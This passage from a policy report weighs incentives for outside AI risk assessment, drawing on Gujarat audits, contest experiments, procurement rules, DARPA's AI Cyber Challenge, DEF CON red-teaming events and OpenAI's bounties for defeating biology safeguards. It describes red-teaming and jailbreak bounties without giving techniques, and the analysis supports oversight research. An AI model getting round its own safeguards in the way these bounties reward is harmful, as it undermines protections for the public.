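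Red-teaming is different because two skilled teams will often find different faults. If the second team finds one that the first missed, the first may have been lenient, unlucky or less inventive. An audit that relies on staff interviews is even harder to repeat, since the staff have already heard the questions. Repeating audits is also expensive. If the shallowest frontier audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, repeating one in five would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost. The whole reform in Gujarat cost around $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment.

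The missing unit of measurement is the more serious problem. In 2023, researchers in China complained that the country's many standards for testing AI often gave different results, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*. Tests have improved since then, but a regulator still can't tell from a score on a hacking test how much danger is acceptable. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing algorithms, describes a similar problem in corporate sustainability reports, where many of the firms that check the reports use standards too general to give readers much practical assurance. This can happen even when the auditors are completely independent of the company.

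Without a common unit, nobody can calculate a fair accuracy bonus. A clearinghouse could pay auditors for agreeing with each other, but that would reward an auditor for guessing the usual verdict and penalise one who noticed something new. A bonus could also conflict with the ban on findings-based payments in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. Gujarat's bonuses rewarded agreement with a re-check, whether the result was good or bad for the plant, so they probably don't violate the purpose of that ban, but they may violate its wording. The letter suggests embedding several organisations and letting them publish their disagreements, which shows readers which conclusions are uncertain, though not who is right.

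Keeping auditors at a distance can also make them less accurate. Semafor describes an early assessment of Anthropic's models by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, whose staff shared few details of their methods in order to stay impartial. Anthropic concluded afterwards that sharing more information in advance would have helped them find worrying behaviour. An auditor assigned to a new developer each year would face this problem every time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and frontier AI seems to be one of those fields.

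Having an outsider assign auditors and paying them from a common fund are the parts of the Gujarat reform that transfer best to AI risk assessment, because neither requires a unit of measurement. Re-checks suit standardised tests. Accuracy bonuses should wait until assessors can agree on what counts as an accurate finding.

### What makes contestants work harder

Researchers have also run experiments on prizes, many of them on TopCoder, a platform where software developers compete to solve programming problems. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, had 1,040 elite developers write software for NASA over ten days, some competing and others cooperating. The researchers gave half of them the arrangement they preferred and assigned the other half without regard to preference, keeping the range of skill the same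 in both halves. Developers who got their preference put in far more effort.

Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that catalogues trials of innovation policy, reports on developers who competed in groups of 20. Those who had wanted to compete performed twice as well as equally skilled developers who were assigned to compete regardless of their wishes, and longer hours explained the whole difference. Few sponsors could get a gain that large by recruiting for skill alone. An AI company that only runs contests will get much less from skilled testers who dislike competing, and might do better to offer them paid work in a team.

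In another ten-day experiment, 260 people in 52 randomly formed teams worked on a complex problem for varying amounts of money. Cash increased their effort but not their collaboration, which depended on whether their teammates were also active. A larger prize is therefore a reasonable way to buy more searching for faults that one person can find alone. If finding a fault takes a biologist and a programmer working closely together, extra money may only get each of them to work longer separately.

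In the simplest model of a contest, each entrant works less as the field grows. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti tested the effect of extra rivals with data on 755 TopCoder contests and 2,775 competitors, whom the platform had randomly assigned to contests of different sizes (Innovation Growth Lab lists the details). Most entrants did worse against more rivals, as the model implies, but Innovation Growth Lab reports that the most skilled did better. A likely reason is that an extra rival is usually an average one, whom a strong competitor can expect to beat with a little more effort. Large contests therefore suit a sponsor who cares only about the single worst flaw in an AI model, since the best entrants are the most likely to find it. A sponsor who wants broad coverage also needs the average entrants and would do better with several small contests.

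How a sponsor divides prize money also affects what people look for. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) ran a field experiment with a large life sciences company that offered either one prize for the best innovation or the same total shared among the ten best. The single prize led to significantly more novel ideas without reducing output on average, and teams produced more under it. This favours offering a single large prize for finding unfamiliar kinds of failure in AI systems. But inventing a product differs from finding a fault, and a tester who expects to lose may keep a minor discovery private if only the winner gets paid.

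These experiments measured how hard people searched and how well they did, but not whether anyone used the results. They also don't establish how contestants respond to uncertain judging. TopCoder can score a program by running it on test cases, while a panel has to debate whether one harmful chatbot answer is worse than another.

### Running such experiments on AI companies

None of these experiments assigned incentives to AI companies. A trial on frontier developers would be difficult because there are so few. Suppose ten companies took part, five under each system for paying auditors, and four in one group but only one in the other fixed the faults their auditors found. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

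Trials on suppliers to government are more practical, because many more companies sell AI products than build frontier models. An agency with the right to test what it buys could tell a random half of its suppliers that it will repeat a fifth of the tests they report. It would repeat the same share for the other half without telling them, as the colleges did in Gujarat, and compare the gaps between reported and repeated scores in the two halves. A company that runs a bug bounty could learn about prizes even more cheaply by offering randomly chosen testers different rewards for the same kind of fault.

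## What purchasing and access rules did in other industries

In older industries, governments and other gatekeepers have changed rules like those proposed for AI, and researchers have studied what followed. These natural experiments and statistical studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody randomly assigned who faced the new rules. But they cover purchasing and access conditions, which the experiments on auditors and contests did not.

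### Green buildings in California

In the 2000s, several Californian cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED). The US Green Building Council, a non-profit, runs LEED. A developer registers a project, earns points for features such as bike racks or the clean-up of contaminated land, and applies for a certificate once the building is complete. The Council's fees were about $2,500, and design work and paperwork added roughly $30,000 for a typical project. Most of these rules did not bind private developers, so any rise in private certification was a side effect.

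*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared 26 cities that had adopted such a rule by 2008 with 180 that had not. It matched the two groups on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' interest in green products. Each year under a rule was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, which the paper estimates was an increase of about 30%. The rules also added about 0.56 government buildings a year, so the effect on private developers was almost four times the effect on the cities' own construction.

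Local expertise also seems to have grown. Architects, engineers and builders can become LEED Accredited Professionals by passing an exam, which cost about $350 in 2004. Cities with a rule gained 9.2 more of these professionals a year than their matched cities, or 22% more, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Simcoe and Toffel think developers and local experts had been waiting for each other until the cities' orders broke the deadlock. The effect was not larger in cities with greener voters, as it should have been if the rules had worked by publicising LEED, or in small markets, as it should have been if they had worked by pushing down suppliers' prices.

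The main weakness is that cities chose whether to adopt a rule. A council may adopt one just as local developers are about to build green anyway, and Prius ownership won't capture that. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the rise in private registrations was no longer statistically significant. They did find a significant but small rise, of 0.15 buildings a year, in 80 neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own. That is some reassurance, since those cities had not chosen the policy.

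Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations, so their result is evidence that a purchasing rule can lead more companies to seek assessment, including companies that sell nothing to the government. Because they did not measure energy use, their result doesn't show whether the buildings improved.

### From self-attestation to outside checks in US defence

The US Defense Department first let its suppliers vouch for their own cybersecurity. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes the poor results. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found they lacked many of the required protections, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply based on a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements.

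After the 2019 audit, the department proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which certified outside firms would inspect suppliers before they could win a contract. Suppliers objected to the cost, and some officials objected to letting private auditors decide who could bid. After receiving about 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. The department estimated that a self-assessment would cost about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment with certification $37,000. Across some 80,000 companies, the difference is $1.8 billion a year.

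These figures describe the system that CMMC is replacing. The department began phasing the programme into contracts in November 2025, mostly with self-assessments, and scheduled wider use of outside certification for a year later. Even if that schedule was kept, outside certification has had only weeks to affect suppliers. The survey is good evidence that self-attestation produced false statements, but it has no comparison group of audited suppliers, so it can't show how many false statements CMMC will prevent. Audits alone may not be enough, since a 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers still listed hundreds of unmet requirements.

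The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme requires much less. It covers five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and the government has required it for some central contracts since 2014. A supplier earns the ordinary certificate by answering a questionnaire, which an outside body reviews. For the "Plus" certificate, an assessor also tests the supplier's computers. A reviewer who sees only a questionnaire can catch missing or unclear answers but will usually miss a confident lie, so the ordinary certificate is stronger evidence than self-attestation but weaker than an audit.

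Schoemaker draws several lessons for AI from the American experience. One is to reserve audits for the riskiest systems. He points out that the White House's 2024 guidance set the same minimum practices for AI that controls a sorting arm on an assembly line as for AI that guides a missile. Another lesson is to train purchasing staff before a rule takes effect. The cybersecurity requirements became mandatory for defence suppliers in 2017, but the Defense Department did not formally require training for its own staff until 2020.

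Schoemaker also recommends outside auditors, as long as the government keeps the final decision. His model is FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use. An outside auditor examines the service and reports to both the company and the government, which then decides whether agencies may use it. Schoemaker attributes FedRAMP's wider acceptance to its having fewer audits and to the government's control over approval. He expects this approach to suit AI because an auditor would examine one product instead of a whole company.

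That last step is doubtful for frontier developers. A FedRAMP for AI would be cheaper than the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, partly because it would omit some of what they most want to know. It would still clearly improve on the General Services Administration's AI clause, which relies on suppliers' attestations and an option to test, much as the Defense Department did before 2019.

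### Medical journals and the registration of trials

Drug companies used to be able to run a clinical trial and keep it secret if they disliked the result. Safety problems with the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil drew public attention to this in the early 2000s. In 2004, a committee of leading medical journals announced that its members would publish only trials that appeared in a public register. New trials had to be registered before any patients enrolled, and trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005.

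The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, listed 13,153 trials on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73%. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that most of the increase came around the deadline. Among trials that tested a treatment or other intervention, registrations by companies rose from 2,064 to 4,734, and those by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825.

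This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the drug scandals might have prompted some registrations anyway. But US law already required companies to register certain trials within the FDA's investigational-drug process, those of drugs for serious conditions, and company registrations rose fastest outside that process, from 77 to 1,348. The timing of the spike is also hard to explain without the journals. Japan's register had a peak in the same month, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, and then took in fewer than 40 trials a month for about two and a half years. So part of the 2005 jump was probably a backlog of trials that had already started, and the first year's figures under a similar rule for AI could overstate its long-run effect.

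Registration did not guarantee useful information. Of the 2,670 intervention trials that companies added between May and October, 24% left the main outcome blank. A company that has not said in advance what it will measure can pick a flattering measure afterwards. The field was optional, and its use varied widely. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, while Novartis did so for 8 of 239. Companies could change quickly when the journals insisted on a detail. The share of Merck's drug and vaccine trials with no specific drug name fell from 91% in May to less than 1% by October.

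Editors did not always apply the registration rule either. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials published in ten leading journals were unregistered. An editor can look up a registration number in about a minute, so this figure gives reason to doubt that purchasing officers will check requirements that are harder to verify.

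### Why results lagged behind registrations

A 2007 US law went further and required sponsors of many trials to post their results, normally within a year of the trial's completion, but compliance was poor. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, by September 2013, 13.4% of trials had reported within 12 months and 38.3% had reported at any time. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials due to report under stricter regulations and found that 40.9% did so on time and 63.8% at any time, with no improvement after July 2018.

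DeVito and colleagues blame weak enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, can fine a sponsor $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, but in spring 2026 it was still sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It had found no results for 29.6% of the trials it analysed. It did not disclose the period covered, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, so the figure may not mean that compliance has improved since 2019. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. In Europe, half of all medicine trials were breaking a new transparency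 law, according to a study cited by Bruckner (2026) in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*.

Companies have a far better record of registering and reporting trials that they needed to get a drug approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Among the 101 trials that the 2007 law did not cover, companies had registered 64% and posted results for 10%. They registered and posted results for all 41 trials that it did cover. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six afterwards. These samples are small and exclude drugs that failed to win approval, for which companies may be more tempted to withhold results.

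A plausible reason for the contrast is that a company seeking approval still wants something from the regulator. Journals have similar leverage over authors who want to publish, but a sponsor with a disappointing result may not want to. By the time results are due, the FDA often has only threats left. A government that buys AI could avoid this problem by withholding the contract, or part of the payment, until the developer has published the assessment and responded to its findings. If it accepts a promise to do so later, it will have the same problem as the FDA.

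### When the company being rated starts to pay

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began to charge the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's grades were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too.

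Jiang and colleagues summarize the average rise as about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise cut the interest on these bonds by about a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974 for an average issue. Moody's ratings are the comparison group, so a general change in the bond market cannot explain the rise.

S&P may have been too harsh before, so its higher grades were not necessarily less accurate. This is the comparison's main weakness as evidence about accuracy. However, grades rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because it expected a high fee, or where the issuer had more need of a favour. Past harshness would not obviously produce that pattern.

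Charging the users of a rating does not always solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so these investors wanted generous grades too. The same could happen with AI if a rule lets a health agency buy only assessed models, because an agency that has already chosen a model will want it to pass. A central fund like Gujarat's would not have this interest in the result.

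### What makes factory auditors report more

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory under different arrangements, so lasting differences between factories do not distort the results.

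When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. The study's main weakness on this point is that it did not assign payers at random. The brands almost always decided who would pay, and the people whom Short and colleagues interviewed said the decision did not depend on a factory's record. Nobody knows the true number of violations either, so a longer list may reflect a better audit or more violations at the factory.

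The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands generally stayed in charge of the audits even when the factories paid for them, whereas Gujarat's plants had chosen their own auditors. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that preventing an AI company from choosing its assessor may matter more than having someone else pay for the assessment.

The auditors themselves made a difference of similar size:

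- Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations.
- Each extra training course that a team's best-trained member had taken went with 0.14 more violations. A graduate degree made no clear difference.
- Longer-serving auditors reported more, though the gain from each further year shrank.
- All-female teams reported about 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more.

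The result on returning auditors conflicts with the case for long assignments in AI. If the 4% loss applies to AI at all, it seems worth accepting in order to have an assessor who knows the developer well, and replacing part of the team each year would probably recover some of it.

Repeat audits recorded fewer violations each time, which could mean that factories fixed their faults or that they learned to hide them. In a study of the same kind of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure and their buyers cared about it. As in Gujarat, finding a fault did most good where someone would act on it. Factories also improved more when the auditors were highly trained and the programme took a cooperative approach, especially when both were true.

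### Three conditions that recur

The purchasing and access rules that changed behaviour most had a gatekeeper that companies could not easily avoid and a requirement that was simple to check. Where a rule required expert work, enough people were already qualified to do it or could qualify quickly.

| Rule | Could companies avoid the gatekeeper? | Cost of checking | Supply of assessors | What happened |
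|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green certification for city buildings | Yes, but governments buy a lot of construction | Low: a public database of projects | Grew quickly through an exam | About 30% more private registrations |
| Self-attested cybersecurity for defence | Hard for firms that depend on defence | High: an inspection of the company's systems | None required | 70% claimed compliance, 13% met the minimum |
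| Registration of trials | Hard for anyone who wanted a leading journal | Very low: a registration number | None needed | 73% more trials in under five months |
| Results of trials, under US law | No gatekeeper, except for drugs awaiting approval | Low: a missing entry is visible | None needed | 40.9% on time |

Five or six cases are too few to prove that these conditions are necessary, and it is easy to find a pattern when the outcomes are already known. The two failures are still informative because each lacked a different condition. The Defense Department had great power over its suppliers but no easy way to tell whether their statements were true. In the case of clinical trials, anyone could see which ones lacked results, but sponsors had little to lose by not reporting them.

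### How far AI meets them

No single government is yet so large a customer that a frontier developer must sell to it. Schoemaker puts US federal contracts for AI at $3.3 billion in 2022, out of more than $760 billion in total. The AI figure must have grown since, but most of the leading developers' customers are private. By contrast, Simcoe and Toffel cite a figure of 26% for governments' share of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and they warn against applying their result where the government is a small buyer.

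The leading journals dealt with this problem by announcing the same condition together, so an author whom one turned away could not avoid the condition by going to another of them. Several governments, or a group of large banks and hospitals, could likewise adopt a common requirement for AI assessments. For biological models, a repository holding data under the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels could enforce a requirement even more effectively, as long as developers cannot get comparable data elsewhere.

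Compliance with a purchasing rule is easy to check only if the rule requires the right information. A purchasing officer can confirm in minutes that an outside assessment exists, but not that a model is safe. The officer could also check a form for facts that fall between these two: which version of the model the assessor examined, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and what they could not examine. These fields need to be compulsory, since some companies left optional fields in the trial registers empty. The registers also show the value of publishing the forms, since DeVito and colleagues could name the sponsors that had missed their deadlines because the register listed every trial and its completion date. No comparable list exists of the AI assessments that companies have promised or owe.

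The drawback of a simple form is that companies may aim for whatever it measures. Simcoe and Toffel note that a sharp threshold can tempt suppliers to settle just above it when they would otherwise have done better. They also warn that a government can lock a market into whichever standard it picks first. That risk is serious in AI while experts still disagree about how to test for the worst dangers.

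Whether there are enough assessors depends on how many audits a rule requires. Auditing each frontier developer would mean perhaps a dozen large audits, closer to FedRAMP than to CMMC. Requiring an audit of every company that sells a product built on those developers' models would recreate the Defense Department's problem, with thousands of firms competing for a few qualified assessors. Demand can increase the number of assessors, as it did among Californian architects, but they only had to study and pass an exam. AI assessors need experience with advanced models, and often need access that only a developer can give.

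Short and colleagues found that courses in auditing helped more than graduate degrees. This is mildly encouraging because a government could fund such courses, although language models are harder to check than fire exits. A government could also announce an audit requirement for the few largest developers a year or two in advance, so that assessors have a reason to hire and train before the first audits are due.

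## What prizes and bug bounties for AI testing have produced

Prizes avoid the shortage of qualified assessors because anyone with a result can claim one. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021) counted 814 competitions run by US agencies on the government's Challenge.gov site between 2010 and 2020. Their prizes totaled about $243 million, or only roughly 0.02% of federal spending on research and development. CSET later counted 607 competitions from 2020 to 2025, though both totals include 2020.

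Crawford and Wulkan's 2021 study identified 71 competitions with an AI focus, worth $21 million. For 2024 alone, CSET found that 27 of 129 competitions were about AI or cybersecurity, with about $36 million in prizes. Neither count shows how many competitions concerned AI risk. Most of the examples in the 2021 study applied AI to other problems, such as spotting errors in reports of drug side effects or reading software licences, so the number that tested AI systems for dangers up to 2020 was below 71, and probably far below it.

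### A government contest to build tools

The largest recent contest paid for AI tools that test other software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its health counterpart. Teams built systems that use language models to find and repair security flaws in open-source programs without human help. The contest is still useful evidence about AI assessment because the organisers planted the flaws and so knew which ones the systems missed.

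Forty-two teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. In August 2024, DARPA (2024) announced awards of $2 million each for the best seven, which went on to the final a year later. Each finalist got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for using language models, and its system ran unaided for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

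In 2020, the organisers of a student contest called HackML built a model to misbehave on certain inputs and challenged entrants to stop the misbehaviour, according to Crawford and Wulkan. The prizes totalled $2,250. A government could run a much larger contest with planted faults and use the scores to decide which assessors to trust. Planting the faults would make it possible to measure what share of them each assessor missed, which can't be done with an ordinary model because nobody knows all its faults.

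The final's ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best methods. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code and logs of all seven systems and concluded that reliability explained most of the gap in scores. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits. But Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. One standard technique, run alone under laboratory conditions, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Zhang and several co-authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they had no obvious reason to play down the difficulty of the competition.

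The scoring rules also affected the result. A working patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, but a team that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of its total. Only 32% of Theori's patches were valid, and without the penalty it would have finished second. Most bug bounties have no such penalty.

### What maintainers fixed afterwards

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the number at 18, with patches for 11. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts it at 27. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports, and says engineers reproduced all 27 flaws before telling the software's maintainers. Maintainers had already fixed a few, and others were crashes that the project did not regard as security problems. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 led to a repair.

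Later results are better documented. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000 by the time this round ended in March 2026. That is an average of $10,000 per flaw. One team, FuzzingBrain, has since used its system on a wider range of open-source software and reported 62 flaws. Woeste says maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Maintainers had also fixed nine of 25 flaws that Team Atlanta found with its newer tools.

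Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA particularly wanted to help, have been slower to respond. A researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. A prize can pay for a tool and its use, but it gives the owner of a vulnerable system no new reason to allow it.

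DARPA says each task in the contest's final cost about $152, which it compares with bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the contest look cheaper than it was, because it leaves out $30.5 million in prizes and two years of development, and a task is not the same as a valid report. However, the finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so others can use them without paying for the development again.

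DARPA's previous contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, had a more direct route to adoption. It paid out about $9 million in prizes by 2016. The Defense Department then gave the winning team an $8 million contract to turn its system into a product and, in 2020, a $45 million contract to deploy it. An agency that wants better tools for testing AI models could announce, along with the prize, that it intends to buy the winning tool.

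### Public testing at DEF CON

The best-known public tests of AI models took place at DEF CON, a yearly hackers' conference in Las Vegas. In August 2023, three non-profit and community groups invited visitors to make chatbots misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* says that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The top three entrants each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

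The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 set tasks and 6,384 submissions. Judges accepted 2,702 of the submissions (42%). Participants held 2,350 conversations about getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights and 191 about inconsistent treatment of minority groups. Listing a risk was therefore not enough to get it tested thoroughly. Higher rewards for the neglected tasks might have helped.

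Those models are long out of date, and the slides give the number of successful attacks but not what the developers changed in response. The event is stronger evidence that thousands of people will test AI for almost no money than that their work made anything safer.

The 2024 event aimed to get more useful reports from fewer people. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it "less flashy and more procedural". Entrants examined one model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. To win the main reward, they had to show that OLMo systematically failed to perform as its documentation described, so a single bad answer was not enough. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

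The organisers had deliberately given little direction, hoping for ideas they had not thought of, but they had to rewrite the rules within a day. After half a day of judging, AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced that the main reward would rise tenfold to $500 and added a $50 reward for a single convincing example. The small reward kept people interested, but it also brought in many similar examples of one common type, and the judges stopped paying $50 for that type at the end of the day. One security engineer was frustrated at first but learned to produce more systematic evidence and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

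Judging the reports was hard work, and McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage. Some cases had no clear answer because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on the user's purpose, or legal in one country and illegal in another. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partners in OLMo's safety programme, so the developer helped decide which criticisms of its own model deserved payment.

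While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the event's version of OLMo was running with its safety filter on a more permissive setting than they had expected. But the contest rewarded people for showing that the model's documentation needed to change, so a winning report could lead to a more accurate description of the model without any change to the model itself.

### OpenAI's bounties on biological safeguards

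Wang and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have started bug bounties that cover AI. OpenAI's biology programme, which deals with one of the gravest risks, pays people who can defeat the safeguards that stop its models from answering dangerous questions about biology. OpenAI writes the questions and gives the top reward for a single method that works on all of them.

The terms of OpenAI's biology bug bounties have changed from round to round. *Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 for success against ChatGPT agent on ten questions, and $10,000 for a less general method. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same amounts for GPT-5. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, kept the $25,000 reward but cut the list to five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the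 programme permanent and private, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI did not say in its July announcement how many people had taken part, whether anyone had won, or what it had fixed, so it is unclear why it doubled the reward. It may have wanted more attempts from skilled people because nobody had succeeded, or it may have learned enough from successful attempts to want more of them. Because the questions and products changed, the rounds would be hard to compare even if the results were public.

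These bounties are closer to second-party than third-party assessment because OpenAI picks the participants, sets the task, judges the results and pays. But participants choose their own methods and can quit, which a contractor under direction cannot easily do.

The April terms also paid the $25,000 only for the first complete success. Anyone who succeeded later could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. If 100 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, each can expect $250 on average even if somebody is certain to win, which is poor pay for work that might take days. With 20 people and $50,000, the figure is $2,500. A smaller private group may therefore get more effort from each person, as contest theory predicts, but produce fewer independent approaches.

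### Does a bigger reward bring more reports?

For ordinary software bugs, a bigger reward does not bring many more reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used data from HackerOne to build an economic model of bug bounties. Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, estimates a median price elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that a 10% higher bounty brings 1% to 2% more reports. The thesis used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of money from other differences between programmes.

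A company that runs a bounty cares more about serious flaws than about the number of reports. Google's July 2024 reward increase provides evidence on serious flaws. The maximum reward for a flaw in its most sensitive services rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive services stayed the same. Wang and colleagues estimated separate elasticities for three overlapping groups of valuable reports.

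| Reports | Change in monthly number | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the most sensitive services | 3 more | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | From 1.5 to 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Flaws of high or critical severity | From 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The number of severe flaws reported rose by more than half, but the average payment for them more than tripled, so the elasticity is about as low as on HackerOne. The elasticity for the most sensitive services is far higher, but it is based on a handful of reports, and the interval is too wide to plan a budget around. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards did not change, saw no significant rise in any group. That makes a coincidence less likely, though Wang and colleagues do not rule one out. They all had ties to Google, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the data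 are private.

The higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers, though not more newcomers overall, and drew experienced researchers towards the most valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional bug hunters go where rewards are highest, while people who stumble on a flaw while using a product will report it for any reasonable sum. If AI testing works the same way, a sponsor should put extra money into its top reward, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and leave the smaller ones unchanged.

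The Google data end in December 2024, before AI-written bug reports became common. A higher reward might now attract many more worthless reports, so the old elasticities could understate both the cost of raising a bounty and the number of reports it brings.

Recognition may matter as much as money. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. They found that prizes drew more entries and that medals mattered more than cash. Victorian makers of farm machinery could use a medal to sell their products. AI testers usually can't, but they do have reputations to build. McGregor and colleagues say that some entrants at DEF CON took part partly to improve their standing on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform that gives its more successful users access to better-paid work. A non-disclosure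 agreement that stops winners from describing their work reduces this reward.

### When nobody wins

A large part of the appeal of prizes is that sponsors usually pay only for success. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a set course. None finished, so DARPA kept the money and learned that none of the vehicles entered could do the job. A year later it offered $2 million, and five teams finished.

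An unclaimed bounty on an AI model is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be sound, or the testers may have been too few, too poorly paid or too alike. Suppose a serious flaw exists and each tester has a 2% chance of finding it. If 50 people search independently, there is a 36% chance that all of them miss it. With 500 people, that chance is close to zero, but only if they search in different ways. At DEF CON in 2024, most submissions targeted the model's refusal to produce harmful content, even though the documentation made many other claims that people could have tested.

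A developer that wants to cite an unclaimed prize as evidence of safety should at least publish how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they spent. It could also plant a flaw of known difficulty and report whether anyone found it. If nobody did, their failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that the system is safe.

Bounties also tend to start after a product is released. OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent when it invited people to attack the safeguards. Criminals could already have exploited any fault found at that stage. Sponsors can offer earlier or deeper access. In 2020, after a qualifying round, the US Air Force let finalists in its Hack-a-Sat competition try to break into a satellite in orbit. A developer could give a similarly selected group access to an unreleased model, where secrecy would be easier to justify than for a product already on the market.

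### Who sets the scope and who keeps the secrets

An organiser that writes the list of tasks can leave out risks it would rather not know about. Five questions on biology don't test whether the same model can help with a cyberattack, deceive its users or do harm that nobody at the company has thought of. Even within biology, the usefulness of the result depends on how good the five questions are.

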